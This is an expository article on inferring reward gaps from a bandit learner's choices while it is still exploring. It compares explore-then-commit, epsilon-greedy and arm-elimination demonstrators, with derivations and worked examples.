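# Inferring rewards from a bandit demonstrator who is still exploring

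## What does it mean to infer rewards from someone who is still learning?

Inferring rewards from a learning demonstrator is a problem in statistics and decision theory. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know, and improves its choices as it receives payoffs. An observer sees each choice but never a payoff, and tries to work out from the choices how good each option is. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives the example of a friend at a casino who plays a row of slot machines and gradually comes to favour some of them. You watch which machines your friend plays and try to infer what your friend believes each one pays.

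### The demonstrator's problem

The demonstrator faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a player has K options, or arms, and pulls one in each of T rounds. Each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution, which the player does not know. The player sees only the reward from the arm it pulled. For example, a news site that picks a headline for each visitor gets a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not, and it never learns whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. The player therefore has to explore, trying arms to learn about them, even though this may mean passing up the arm that looks best so far.

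The mean reward of arm i is μᵢ, and the mean reward of the best arm is μ*. The gap of arm i, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, is the average loss from pulling arm i once instead of the best arm. The pull count nᵢ is the number of times the demonstrator has pulled arm i. Regret is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm in every round, and it equals each arm's gap times its expected pull count, summed over the arms. A demonstrator is no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

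The running example has two arms that pay either 0 or 1. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.75 and arm 2 with probability 0.25, so the gap between their mean rewards is 0.5. The demonstrator plays T = 10,000 rounds. If it chose between the arms by tossing a fair coin in every round, it would pull arm 2 about 5,000 times, for a regret of 2,500. If it abandoned arm 2 after pulling it 100 times, its regret would be 50.

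### Why an expert reveals so little

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Economists do the same under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. Rewards are useful to infer because they carry over to circumstances in which the agent has not yet been observed. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the rate, so the record offers little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to compute how the market would respond to other rates, which a model that only copied past purchases could not have done.

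To infer rewards from behaviour, the observer has to assume something about how behaviour depends on rewards. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but this doesn't determine the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that even an observer who knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses actions faces an unbounded set of reward functions that fit. The observer wants a reward function to choose behaviour in a new environment, but functions in this set can lead to different behaviour there.

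A bandit demonstrator who knew the means in the running example would pull arm 1 ten thousand times. It would do the same if the means were 0.75 and 0.74, or 0.02 and 0.01. The observed sequence has probability one under every pair of means with μ₁ > μ₂ and probability zero under every pair with μ₁ < μ₂, so we can infer only which arm is best, even with another million rounds. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when different values of it always produce different distributions of observed choices. Here the best arm is identifiable, but the gap between the means is not.

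An observer can estimate the gap between the arms' means from occasional mistakes only by assuming something about how those mistakes arise. Suppose the demonstrator knows the means but pulls arm 2, the worse arm, in one round out of ten. If it would make mistakes at that rate regardless of the gap, the rate measures only its carelessness. The observer can learn about the gap if the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. Under the common softmax rule, which makes the probability of pulling arm i proportional to exp(μᵢ/β), one mistake in ten implies a gap of about 2.2β. That is 0.5 if β is 0.23 and 0.22 if β is 0.1, and the observer can't determine β from the choices alone.

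### Watching during learning

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to artificial intelligence researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work assumed instead that the demonstrator had finished learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) remark in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that this assumption makes "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, since the observed agent is not doing any reinforcement learning.

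A learner reveals more about rewards than an expert does, because it has to try the worse arm to find out that it is worse, and when it gives up on that arm may depend on how much worse the arm is. If the arms' average rewards differ by 0.5, a couple of dozen pulls of each are usually enough to tell which is better. With a gap of 0.05, the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many, because the required number of pulls grows with the inverse square of the gap. An observer who knows how the demonstrator decides to give up on an arm can therefore estimate the gap from the number of pulls. Guo and colleagues do this for two standard kinds of demonstrator, arm elimination and UCB, using only a single demonstration.

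All this requires the observer to recognise that the demonstrator is still learning. Chan and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. In their setting, a person requests an arm, a robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. A robot that always pulls the most requested arm does well if the person already knows the payoffs and errs only occasionally. But if the person is still learning and greedily requests whichever arm has paid best so far, the two can get stuck on the worse arm. After an unlucky start, the person stops requesting the better arm, so the robot stops pulling it and no new evidence corrects the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits this happens with positive probability, so on average the pair keeps losing a fixed amount per round.

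There is still little research on Russell's version of the question, and it is rather scattered. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) lists only one earlier work that deals directly with the inverse problem for bandits, and it is neither Chan and colleagues' nor Guo and colleagues'. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) extends the question beyond bandits to agents whose actions also change the situation they face next. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's learning rate and that the rate is small.

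### The inverse bandit problem

Chan and colleagues defined the inverse bandit problem as recovering the parameters of the reward distributions from the arm pulls alone. Guo and colleagues restrict it to the means and add a measure of success. The input is the sequence of arms I₁, I₂, …, I_T. The rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T stay hidden. The output is an estimate μ̂ᵢ for every arm except the best one, and the error for arm i is

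E|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ|,

where the expectation runs over the luck of the rewards and over the sequence of pulls that results. If the observer puts arm 2 of the running example at 0.30, it is off by 0.05 in that run. Measuring the error arm by arm is strict, because an accurate figure for a frequently pulled arm cannot make up for a poor one elsewhere, and the rarely pulled arms are the hard ones.

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the demonstration gets longer. Consistency requires more than identifiability, which concerns the whole distribution of choices. An observer could learn that distribution only by rerunning the demonstration endlessly, but in the inverse bandit problem the observer sees just one run.

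An important difference between papers is how much they assume the observer knows about the demonstrator. Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the algorithm and its settings. This is reasonable when, for example, the demonstrator is a laboratory that used off-the-shelf bandit software to find the best battery-charging protocol, and the observer wants to know how the rejected protocols performed without rerunning the experiments. Petriconi and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator belongs to a broad family of randomised no-regret algorithms, but they also require that the observer can estimate the probability that it pulls each arm.

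### What no amount of watching reveals

Suppose the casino adds a bonus of 0.1 to every payout on both arms. Every sample mean rises by 0.1, but the differences between them don't change, so a demonstrator that decides by comparing arms makes the same pulls as before. The observer therefore cannot detect a common shift in the means, however long the demonstration lasts. Guo and colleagues deal with this by telling the observer the best mean, μ*, but not which arm has it. In the running example, the observer knows that the best mean is 0.75, estimates the gap between the arms, and subtracts it from 0.75 to get the other arm's mean. The observer could instead report the gap alone, without knowing μ*, and the error would be the same size.

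The invariance holds exactly when the constant is added to every reward. Lowering the two success probabilities to 0.65 and 0.15 is slightly different, because the spread of a 0/1 reward depends on its mean, so the distribution of the demonstrator's choices would change a little. Guo and colleagues do not try to use this small difference.

It also matters that the demonstrator compares arms with each other and not with an outside standard. Chan and colleagues discuss a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats the last arm if it paid 1 and switches if it paid 0. Each pull therefore reveals the previous reward, so an observer can learn every reward but the last. In the running example, the observer would see arm 1 repeated after about 75% of its pulls and arm 2 after about 25%. These rates match the arms' means, so the observer can estimate the means without knowing μ*. However, this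 demonstrator never settles on the better arm. It spends a quarter of its rounds on arm 2, which gives a regret of about 1,250 over 10,000 rounds, so it is not no-regret.

### Five goals, from weak to strong

The observer can try to infer more than the gaps, or less. With only two arms, some of these goals are equivalent, so the table adds a third arm with mean 0.5 to the running example.

| Goal | What the observer would report | What the report is good for |
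|---|---|---|
| Best arm | Arm 1 is best | Choosing an arm |
| Ranking | Arm 1, then arm 3, then arm 2 | Choosing when arm 1 is unavailable |
| Gaps up to a common factor | Arm 2 falls short by twice as much as arm 3 | Comparing one shortfall with another |
| Gaps | The shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.25 | Deciding whether a cheaper arm is worth its lower reward |
| Means | 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 | Comparing the arms with an option outside the bandit |

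Guo and colleagues regard ranking as the easy part, since the observer can order the arms by pull count. But Petriconi and colleagues stress that an observer who doesn't see the rewards cannot be certain which arm is best, and they measure gaps from the most-pulled arm instead. For Guo and colleagues' demonstrators, the most-pulled arm is the best one with high probability once the demonstration is long enough. When the demonstrators' algorithms are at their least exploratory setting, the sufficient condition for this requires about 2,400 rounds in the two-armed running example, well under the 10,000 available.

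The third goal is the natural one when the observer knows what kind of algorithm it is watching but not the algorithm's constants. With two arms, meeting this goal reveals nothing about the size of the gap, because there is only one gap, and a gap known up to an unknown factor could be any positive number. Recovering the means from the gaps is the shift problem again, and if the demonstrator only compares arms, the observer needs outside knowledge of μ* to solve it.

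The word "gap" has one more ambiguity, which arises only because the demonstrator is still learning. It acts on the gap it believes in, based on the rewards it has seen so far, and this can differ from the true gap. In the running example, after four pulls of each arm, there is a chance of about 11% that arm 2 has paid at least as much as arm 1. The believed gap is then zero or negative, while the true gap is still 0.5. Petriconi and colleagues try to infer the believed gap because, they argue, it is the only reward-related quantity that a learner's actions can reveal without further information. Guo and colleagues try to infer the true gap, which is possible because the demonstrator's sample means approach the true means as the pull counts grow. But pulls of arm 2 also become rare as the demonstrator settles on arm 1, and once it plays arm 1 almost every time, very different gaps lead to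 practically the same behaviour, as they do with an expert.

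## Why does a fixed exploration schedule hide the rewards?

An observer can infer a reward gap from pull counts only if the gap influenced them. Under some sensible learning methods, the demonstrator decides how much to explore before it sees any rewards, so the gap does not affect the counts. The simplest example is explore-then-commit. A company shows two website layouts to equal numbers of visitors for a while, then uses the better performer for the rest of the month. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) use this example in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* and point out that the company can fix the length of the trial in advance or decide it as the results come in. If it fixes the length in advance, an observer of its choices learns almost nothing about how much better the winning layout was.

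### Explore-then-commit

In the version that Slivkins describes, the demonstrator pulls each arm N times, compares the sample means and plays the arm with the highest one in all remaining rounds. It has to choose N before the first round. With two arms, exploring costs at most N, since each pull of the worse arm loses at most 1. After N pulls, a sample mean usually lies within about √(log T/N) of the true mean. If the demonstrator then commits to the wrong arm, the two arms' means are probably not much further apart than that, so each remaining round costs little. Up to constants, the regret is at most

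N + T·√(log T/N).

The first term grows with N and the second shrinks. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, they balance when N is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) as well. This holds on every bandit, so the demonstrator is no-regret. The calculation doesn't use the gap, which the demonstrator doesn't know when it chooses N.

Guo and colleagues use a variant of this demonstrator as a counterexample. It pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the arm that looks best. In the running example, T^(2/3) is about 464, so the demonstrator pulls each arm about 232 times before committing, for a regret of about 116. Now suppose that arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.35 instead of 0.25, which reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.4. The demonstrator still pulls arms at random for 464 rounds, and the chance that it then commits to the wrong arm is below one in a billion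 with either gap. In both cases, the observer sees 464 random pulls followed by 9,536 pulls of arm 1.

If the observer knows that the gap is either 0.5 or 0.4, its best answer is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.05 in either case. Any other answer has a larger error for one of the two gaps. A longer demonstration doesn't help, because the exploratory phase grows with T and wrong commitments become even rarer.

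Guo and colleagues remark that this demonstrator's pulls provide no information about the rewards. This is true of the exploratory pulls, but the arm the demonstrator commits to depends on the rewards, so the observer can infer which arm is probably best. If the observer knows the best mean, the gap is also identifiable in the strict sense, because a larger gap always makes a wrong commitment slightly less likely. But the difference in probability is less than one in a billion, which is too small to help an observer who sees only a single run.

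*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler demonstrator, one that always pulls arm 1. This demonstrator has no regret if all arms give the same reward, and none if arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Its pulls are the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the observer's average error is at least half the distance between the two reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the most one can hope to learn from a no-regret demonstrator is which action is best. Learning that much is easy, because an observer that copied the demonstrator's previous pull in every round would lose at most 1 more than the demonstrator.

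An observer can't do better by assuming that the demonstrator would be no-regret on every bandit. That assumption excludes a demonstrator that always pulls arm 1, which learns nothing and has regret that grows in proportion to T when arm 2 is better. But it doesn't exclude explore-then-commit, the demonstrator in Guo and colleagues' counterexample, which keeps its regret to about T^(2/3) on every bandit.

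### Exploring by coin flip

Slivkins notes that explore-then-commit performs terribly while it explores, and that spreading exploration over time is usually better. Epsilon-greedy spreads it by having the demonstrator explore in round t with probability εₜ, pulling an arm at random. Otherwise the demonstrator pulls the leader, the arm with the highest sample mean so far. If εₜ falls roughly as t^(−1/3), the regret up to round t is again about t^(2/3), and the demonstrator doesn't need to know T in advance. In the running example, it would explore in about 695 of the 10,000 rounds and pull arm 2 in about half of those. If ε stayed at 0.1 instead, it would pull arm 2 in at least one round out of twenty forever, so it would not be no-regret.

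*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the choice probabilities for K arms as 1 − ε + ε/K for the leading arm and ε/K for each of the others. These depend on which arm is ahead but not on how far ahead it is. With two arms, the demonstrator pulls the trailing arm with probability ε/2 whether it trails by 0.01 or by 0.5. Even an observer who knew the exact probabilities in every round would learn only which arm was leading. By contrast, the randomised demonstrators that Petriconi and colleagues study become less likely to pull an arm as its believed gap grows.

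Epsilon-greedy reveals a little more than explore-then-commit, because the observer can often tell when the leader changes. After four pulls of each arm, the chance that arm 2's total reward is at least as high as arm 1's is about 19% with a gap of 0.4 and 11% with a gap of 0.5. Frequent changes of leader are therefore weak evidence of a small gap. But after 100 pulls of each arm, the chance that arm 2 is ahead is below one in a million for both gaps, so the observer sees almost no further changes.

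These early hints never yield a consistent estimate, however long the demonstration runs. The argument for this is a new derivation, not a published result. Suppose the demonstrator pulls both arms infinitely often, decides when and what to explore by coip flips that are independent of the rewards, and breaks ties in favor of arm 1.

Each sample mean converges to the true mean, so arm 1 eventually takes the lead and keeps it. A complete history of leaders is therefore a finite string of 1s and 2s followed by 1s forever. There are only countably many such histories, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

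With the coin flips held fixed, any history of leaders that can occur has positive probability whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.4. This is because any finite sequence of 0/1 rewards is possible with either gap, and arm 1 then has a positive chance of keeping its lead from that point on in both cases.

The flips and the history of leaders together determine every pull. When the gap is 0.5, a consistent estimator must converge to 0.5 on essentially all the pull sequences that arise, at least along some subsequence of rounds. This must hold for every history of leaders, because each has positive probability. But the same pull sequences arise when the gap is 0.4, and the estimator would converge to 0.5 then too. So no estimator can be consistent for both gaps.

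It matters that the histories are countable. When a biased coin is tossed endlessly, by contrast, no single infinite sequence of heads and tails has positive probability, and the proportion of heads reveals the bias. Each toss adds information, whereas an epsilon-greedy demonstrator eventually stops making choices that depend on the rewards.

Every no-regret epsilon-greedy demonstrator pulls both arms forever. If its exploration died out, an unlucky start could leave it on the wrong arm for good. Assuming that the coin flips are independent is more restrictive. A demonstrator that explored less once one arm was clearly ahead would violate this assumption, and its exploration might then reveal the gap. The proof also requires that there be a single best arm and that any finite sequence of rewards that can occur with one gap can occur with the other. It also assumes that a longer demonstration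 continues the same schedule. Explore-then-commit uses a new schedule for each T, so it needs the separate calculation above.

### One run and many runs

This changes if the observer can watch many independent runs on the same arms. The observer can then count how often the demonstrator commits to the wrong arm, and that frequency depends on the gap.

The calculation is simplest in the setting that Garivier and colleagues use, with two arms and Gaussian rewards of variance 1. If the demonstrator pulls each arm n times, the difference between the sample means is Gaussian with mean Δ and variance 2/n. The demonstrator therefore commits to the wrong arm with probability

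p = Φ(−Δ·√(n/2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a gap of 0.5 and 8 pulls per arm, this is Φ(−1), or about 16%. With a gap of 0.4 it is about 21%. An observer who knows n can solve for the gap:

Δ = −√(2/n)·Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose that 841 of 1,000 runs end on one arm and 159 on the other. The observer assumes the less common choice is the mistake and estimates p as 0.159 and the gap as 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.024 for the gap. With 100 runs, the standard error would be about 0.076.

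This method works only if the demonstrator commits to the wrong arm reasonably often. With 232 pulls per arm, the Gaussian demonstrator would do so about once in 28 million runs. An observer of 1,000 runs would almost certainly see no mistakes and could conclude only that the gap isn't very small. For a gap of 0.5, the observer's estimate is most accurate when the demonstrator pulls each arm about 20 times, and further exploration makes it less accurate. By contrast, more exploration improves the estimates for the arm-elimination and UCB demonstrators that Guo and colleagues study.

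The runs also have to have the same gap. If a thousand shoppers try two brands of coffee and settle on one, they don't provide a thousand runs of the same bandit unless their tastes are the same. The proportion who choose each brand may reflect differences in taste more than mistakes. Guo and colleagues contrast their single-demonstration methods with earlier research on improving demonstrators, which estimates quantities for a whole population and needs many demonstrations.

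### Schedules tuned to the gap

The length of a fixed schedule can depend on the gap between two arms if whoever sets the schedule already knows the gap. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) considers a demonstrator that knows the gap but not which arm is better. This demonstrator can choose the number of exploratory pulls to suit the gap. If it didn't know the gap, it could use T^(2/3) exploratory pulls instead.

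An upper bound on regret in *Online Learning* (2019) shows why the gap matters. For two arms and m exploratory pulls of each, the bound is

mΔ + (T − 2m)·Δ·exp(−mΔ²/4).

The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of possibly committing to the wrong arm. When the gap is large, the exponential shrinks quickly and a small m is enough. Garivier and colleagues give a more precise choice for Gaussian rewards, which is

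n = (2/Δ²)·W(T²Δ⁴/32π), rounded up,

where W(y) is the solution of W·exp(W) = y. For 10,000 rounds this gives 71 pulls of each arm if the gap is 0.5 and 101 if it is 0.4.

An observer who knows the formula and sees 142 exploratory rounds can infer that whoever tuned the schedule believed the gap was about 0.5. The demonstrator's rewards did not affect the number of exploratory rounds. If the tuner had wrongly believed the gap was 0.4, the demonstrator would have explored for 202 rounds and the observer would have inferred 0.4. The tuner's belief may be worth knowing if it was based on good evidence, such as an earlier trial, but the demonstrator didn't learn it by pulling the arms.

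Garivier and colleagues call fixed schedules "hopeless" when the gap is unknown, because no exploration length suits every gap. They hold the demonstrator to a high standard, which is regret that grows only as log T, but a schedule that explores for T^(2/3) rounds is still no-regret.

### When the rewards decide when to stop

Guo and colleagues conclude that an observer can estimate the rewards only if the demonstrator is instance-adaptive, for example if its pulls differ when the gaps change. Taken literally, this includes epsilon-greedy, because which arms lead early on depends on the gap. The condition therefore has to concern the amount of exploration, which in epsilon-greedy does not depend on the rewards. Instance-adaptivity is also not enough on its own, because the observer must know something about how the demonstrator's exploration changes with the gap.

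Slivkins considers it a big flaw of both explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy that they ignore past rewards when deciding how much to explore, because this raises the demonstrator's own regret. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), such demonstrators can't improve on a regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. With two arms, a demonstrator that adapts its exploration can reduce this to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A demonstrator that wants low regret therefore has a reason to make its exploration depend on the gap between the arms' mean rewards.

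The problem comes from fixing the schedule in advance, not from the sharp break between exploring and committing. Garivier and colleagues define explore-then-commit so that the stopping time may depend on the rewards, which makes a fixed schedule a special case. One of their rules, closely related to arm elimination, pulls the two arms alternately and stops once the difference between the sample means exceeds √(4·log(T/2n)/n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of pulls of each arm so far. This threshold falls as n grows, so a larger difference exceeds it sooner. The table shows how many times each type of demonstrator pulls each arm before it commits, for Gaussian rewards and 10,000 rounds.

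| Gap | Fixed at T^(2/3) rounds | Fixed and tuned to the gap | Stopped by the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 232 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 232 | 101 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 232 | 677 | 756 |

The last column assumes that the sample means equal the true means. In a real run, luck would make the demonstrator stop earlier or later. For long demonstrations, the tuned schedule and the reward-dependent rule both have a regret of about 4·log T/Δ. But the schedule can only be tuned if the gap is known in advance. A demonstrator using the reward-dependent rule starts without knowing the gap, so how long it explores reflects what it has learned from the rewards.

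An observer can infer the reward gap if the time at which the demonstrator stops exploring an arm depends on the rewards. Mixing exploration with exploitation isn't enough, since epsilon-greedy and UCB both do this, but the observer can infer the gap only from UCB.

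## How does arm elimination reveal how bad each arm is?

An arm-elimination demonstrator pulls its remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its rewards look clearly worse than another arm's. The number of pulls an arm gets before it is dropped depends on its gap, which is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. An observer who knows the demonstrator's rule for dropping arms can therefore estimate an arm's gap from its pull count.

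### The elimination rule

*Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) presents successive elimination, an algorithm designed to find the best arm with a chosen probability of error. The demonstrator isn't given the gaps, so it has to use the rewards to decide when it has enough samples.

The version that Guo and colleagues study is meant to keep regret low, and works as follows:

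1. All K arms start in play.
2. The demonstrator makes one pass, pulling each surviving arm once.
3. It computes each surviving arm's sample mean and a confidence width C. The width is the same for all of them, because they have all had the same number of pulls, n.
4. It drops every arm whose sample mean is at least 2C below the highest sample mean.
5. It goes back to step 2 until only one arm is left, and then pulls that arm in all remaining rounds.

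The confidence width is

C(n) = √(2(T^α − 1)/(αn)).

C shrinks as the demonstrator pulls the arms, so a smaller difference between sample means becomes enough for removal. Step 4 has a factor of 2 because both sample means are uncertain. If each true mean lies within C of its sample mean, and two sample means are more than 2C apart, then the arm with the higher sample mean also has the higher true mean. Slivkins describes the same test using intervals, where the demonstrator abandons an arm when the confidence interval around its sample mean lies entirely below another arm's.

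The exploration parameter α is at least 0 and less than 1. The formula is undefined at α = 0 but has a limit there. For small α, T^α is approximately 1 + α·log T, where log is the natural logarithm, so (T^α − 1)/α approaches log T and the width approaches √(2·log T/n), the width in Slivkins's textbook. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of n rewards between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than this width with probability at most 2/T⁴. In the running example, the chance that either arm's sample mean ever differs from its true mean by that much is at most four in a trillion. As long as neither does, the demonstrator cannot drop the better arm.

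A larger α increases the width, so the demonstrator explores more. Guo and colleagues include α only to get a range of demonstrators, whose regret grows roughly as T^α, or as log T in the limit. A demonstrator trying only to maximize its own reward would have no reason to use a large α.

### Reading the gap from the last pull

The observer first takes the most-pulled arm to be the best. For every other arm, it finds the switching round, which is the round of the arm's last pull, and reports twice the confidence width at that moment:

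Δ̂ᵢ = 2C(nᵢ) = √(8(T^α − 1)/(αnᵢ)).

An observer who knows the best mean μ* can estimate the mean of arm i as μ* − 2C(nᵢ). The observer needs only each arm's total pull count nᵢ from the demonstration.

To see why this works, let D(n) be the amount by which arm i's sample mean trails the leader's after n pulls of each. The demonstrator dropped arm i after n pulls, so D(n) was at least 2C(n). It had not dropped the arm one pass earlier, so D(n − 1) was less than 2C(n − 1). A single pass changes very little. One new reward between 0 and 1 can move a sample mean by at most 1/n, so the difference between two sample means moves by at most 2/n. Therefore

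2C(n) ≤ D(n) < 2C(n − 1) + 2/n.

In the running example, with α near 0 and T = 10,000, 2C(n) is √(73.7/n). Suppose the sample means equal the true means, so D is exactly 0.5. After 294 pulls of each arm, 2C is 0.5006 and the demonstrator keeps arm 2. After 295 pulls of each, 2C is 0.4998 and the demonstrator drops arm 2. The observer sees 590 alternating pulls followed by 9,410 pulls of arm 1, and reports a gap of 0.50.

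In a real run the sample means would not equal the true means. But if the observer sees 295 pulls of arm 2, the inequality implies that the sample means differed by between 0.4998 and 0.5074 when the demonstrator dropped the arm. So the observer learns almost exactly what the demonstrator believed the gap was at that moment, and the demonstrator shares most of the observer's error about the true gap. After 295 pulls of each arm, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of about 0.036. In about two runs out of three, the demonstrator would drop arm 2 after between 257 and 342 pulls, and the observer would report a gap between 0.54 (at 257 pulls) and 0.46 (at 342 pulls).

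An observer who had seen all 295 of arm 2's rewards and knew that arm 1's mean was 0.75 could have estimated the gap with a standard error of about 0.025. Seeing only the choices makes the error about 40% larger. The increase comes from arm 1, because the demonstrator compares arm 2 with arm 1's sample mean, and the observer can't correct for random variation in arm 1's rewards even if it knows the true mean. The estimate is also biased slightly upward, by less than 0.01 here, because the demonstrator tends to drop an arm when the difference in sample means happens to be high.

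With the third arm from earlier, whose mean is 0.5, the demonstrator would typically drop arm 2 after pulling it 295 times, then alternate between arms 1 and 3 until it had pulled each about 1,179 times. The observer would report gaps of 0.50 for arm 2 and 0.25 for arm 3.

Regret analysis has long used part of this argument. Slivkins shows that if an arm is still in play after n pulls, its gap is almost certainly at most 4C(n), or as he puts it, "an arm played many times cannot be too bad". This limits the demonstrator's regret, but in the running example the observer learns only that the gap is at most 1, which is true of any two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues also use the fact that the demonstrator dropped the arm, which rules out very small gaps.

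### How accurate the estimate is

The main theorem in Guo and colleagues' paper bounds the expected error for each worse arm:

E|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ c·√(log(n√K)/n).

Here n is the expected pull count of arm i over the whole demonstration, K is the number of arms, and c is a constant that is the same for every bandit. The theorem does not give a value for c, so it describes how the error shrinks but not how large it is in a particular case. It also states that n is at least a constant times (T^α − 1)/(αΔᵢ²), which grows without limit as T grows, even when α is near 0, so the estimator is consistent. The same bound holds for UCB demonstrators, though the proof is harder. No other estimator could improve on this bound by much more than the logarithm.

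The theorem requires the demonstration to be long enough:

T ≥ 64·Σ (T^α − 1)/(αΔᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. This is the condition that makes the most-pulled arm very likely to be the best one, and the two-armed running example meets it easily when α is near 0. With the third arm, the right-hand side rises to about 11,800, so 10,000 rounds are too few. Yet the demonstrator would typically have dropped both worse arms after about 2,650 rounds, so the estimator would usually work well anyway. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

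A demonstration can be too short, however. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the demonstrator can pull each arm at most 5,000 times, and 2C is then still 0.12. If the gap were 0.05, the demonstrator would probably alternate between the arms to the end. The observer could infer that the gap was probably small, but not how small or which arm was better.

The estimate can also converge very slowly. When α is near 0, the pull count grows only as log T, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(log T). To halve the error of 0.036 in the running example, the demonstrator would have to pull arm 2 four times as many times, which would take 10¹⁶ rounds instead of 10⁴. Petriconi and colleagues make this point about demonstrators with logarithmic regret in general, and add that the error shrinks faster only if the demonstrator deliberately explores more than it otherwise would. The table shows the effect of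 this extra exploration in the running example. The two positive values of α are the ones Guo and colleagues use in their simulations.

| α | Pulls of arm 2 | Demonstrator's regret | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 295 | 148 | 0.036 |
| 0.15 | 636 | 318 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 1,152 | 576 | 0.018 |

At α = 0.5, the demonstrator would have to pull each arm 6,336 times before it could drop arm 2, and 10,000 rounds are too few for that. So a larger α helps the observer only if the demonstration is long enough for the demonstrator to finish exploring.

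### Why the theorem holds

The inequality above shows that 2C is close to the difference between the sample means at removal. We still need to show that those sample means are close to the true means. This is not obvious, because the demonstrator drops an arm when its rewards look bad, so the time of removal depends on the same rewards that go into the sample mean.

Guo and colleagues, like Slivkins, deal with this by imagining that each arm has a tape that already holds all its future rewards, and that each pull reveals the next one. The contents of the tape don't depend on when the demonstrator stops, so one can bound the error of the sample mean for every possible stopping point at once. The bound then holds at whichever point the demonstrator chooses.

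The first step is to set an upper limit on how many times the demonstrator pulls arm i. Let κᵢ = 4(T^α − 1)/(αΔᵢ²). After 8κᵢ pulls, the confidence width C has fallen to a quarter of the gap Δᵢ. If both sample means are within C of the true means, they differ by at least Δᵢ − 2C = 2C, so the demonstrator drops the arm. In the running example, this limit is 1,179 pulls, four times the typical number. The limit also explains the condition on T, under which the worse arms together take up at most half of the rounds and the best arm gets the rest.

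The next step needs a tighter bound on the sample means. At removal, 2C is roughly equal to the gap. Knowing only that each sample mean is within C of the true mean would therefore allow an error as large as the gap itself, and this would not improve with a longer demonstration. But the width C has to cover all T cells of the tape, and the demonstrator never gets past the first 8κᵢ cells of a worse arm. Over this shorter stretch, the sample means of all the arms still in play stay within

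√(log(8κᵢ√K)/n)

of the true means, except with probability at most 1/(2κᵢ). In the running example, this bound is about 0.16 at removal, compared with 0.25 for C. The improvement grows with T. When α is near 0, κᵢ is proportional to log T, so the logarithm in the new bound grows only as log log T, while n still grows as log T. The bound therefore goes to zero.

This works only if the demonstrator doesn't drop the arm after just a few pulls. In the running example it can't do so before the 74th pull, because until then 2C is greater than 1 and two sample means can't differ by more than 1. A minimum like this would be enough to prove consistency for a fixed gap. To get the right dependence on small gaps, Guo and colleagues show that the pull count is almost certainly at least a fixed fraction of κᵢ. Both sample means are very likely to stay within √(3/4)·C of the true means. In that case they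 differ by at most √3·C + Δᵢ, which is less than 2C as long as C is more than about 3.7 times the gap, so the demonstrator can't drop the arm until C has fallen below that level.

The total error is at most the sum of three parts: the slack in the inequality for D(n), the error in the leader's sample mean, and the error in arm i's sample mean. The slack shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible. With more than two arms, the leader at the time of removal may not be the best arm, and the highest of several sample means tends to be too high. But the leader's sample mean can exceed μ* only if the demonstrator overestimates the leader, and can fall below μ* only if the demonstrator underestimates the best arm. So it is enough to bound the error for all the surviving arms, which introduces the √K inside the logarithm.

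### What the observer must know

To use the estimator, the observer must know the demonstrator's elimination rule, the formula for the width, and the values of T and α. Petriconi and colleagues call this a white-box setting. The next table shows what an observer of the running example would report after seeing 295 pulls of arm 2 if it were wrong about one of these.

| Observer's mistake | Reported gap |
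|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Takes T to be 100,000 | 0.56 |
| Takes α to be 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Leaves out the 2 under the root in the width | 0.35 |
| Assumes Even-Dar and colleagues' width | 0.48 |
| Assumes Garivier and colleagues' stopping rule | 0.20 |

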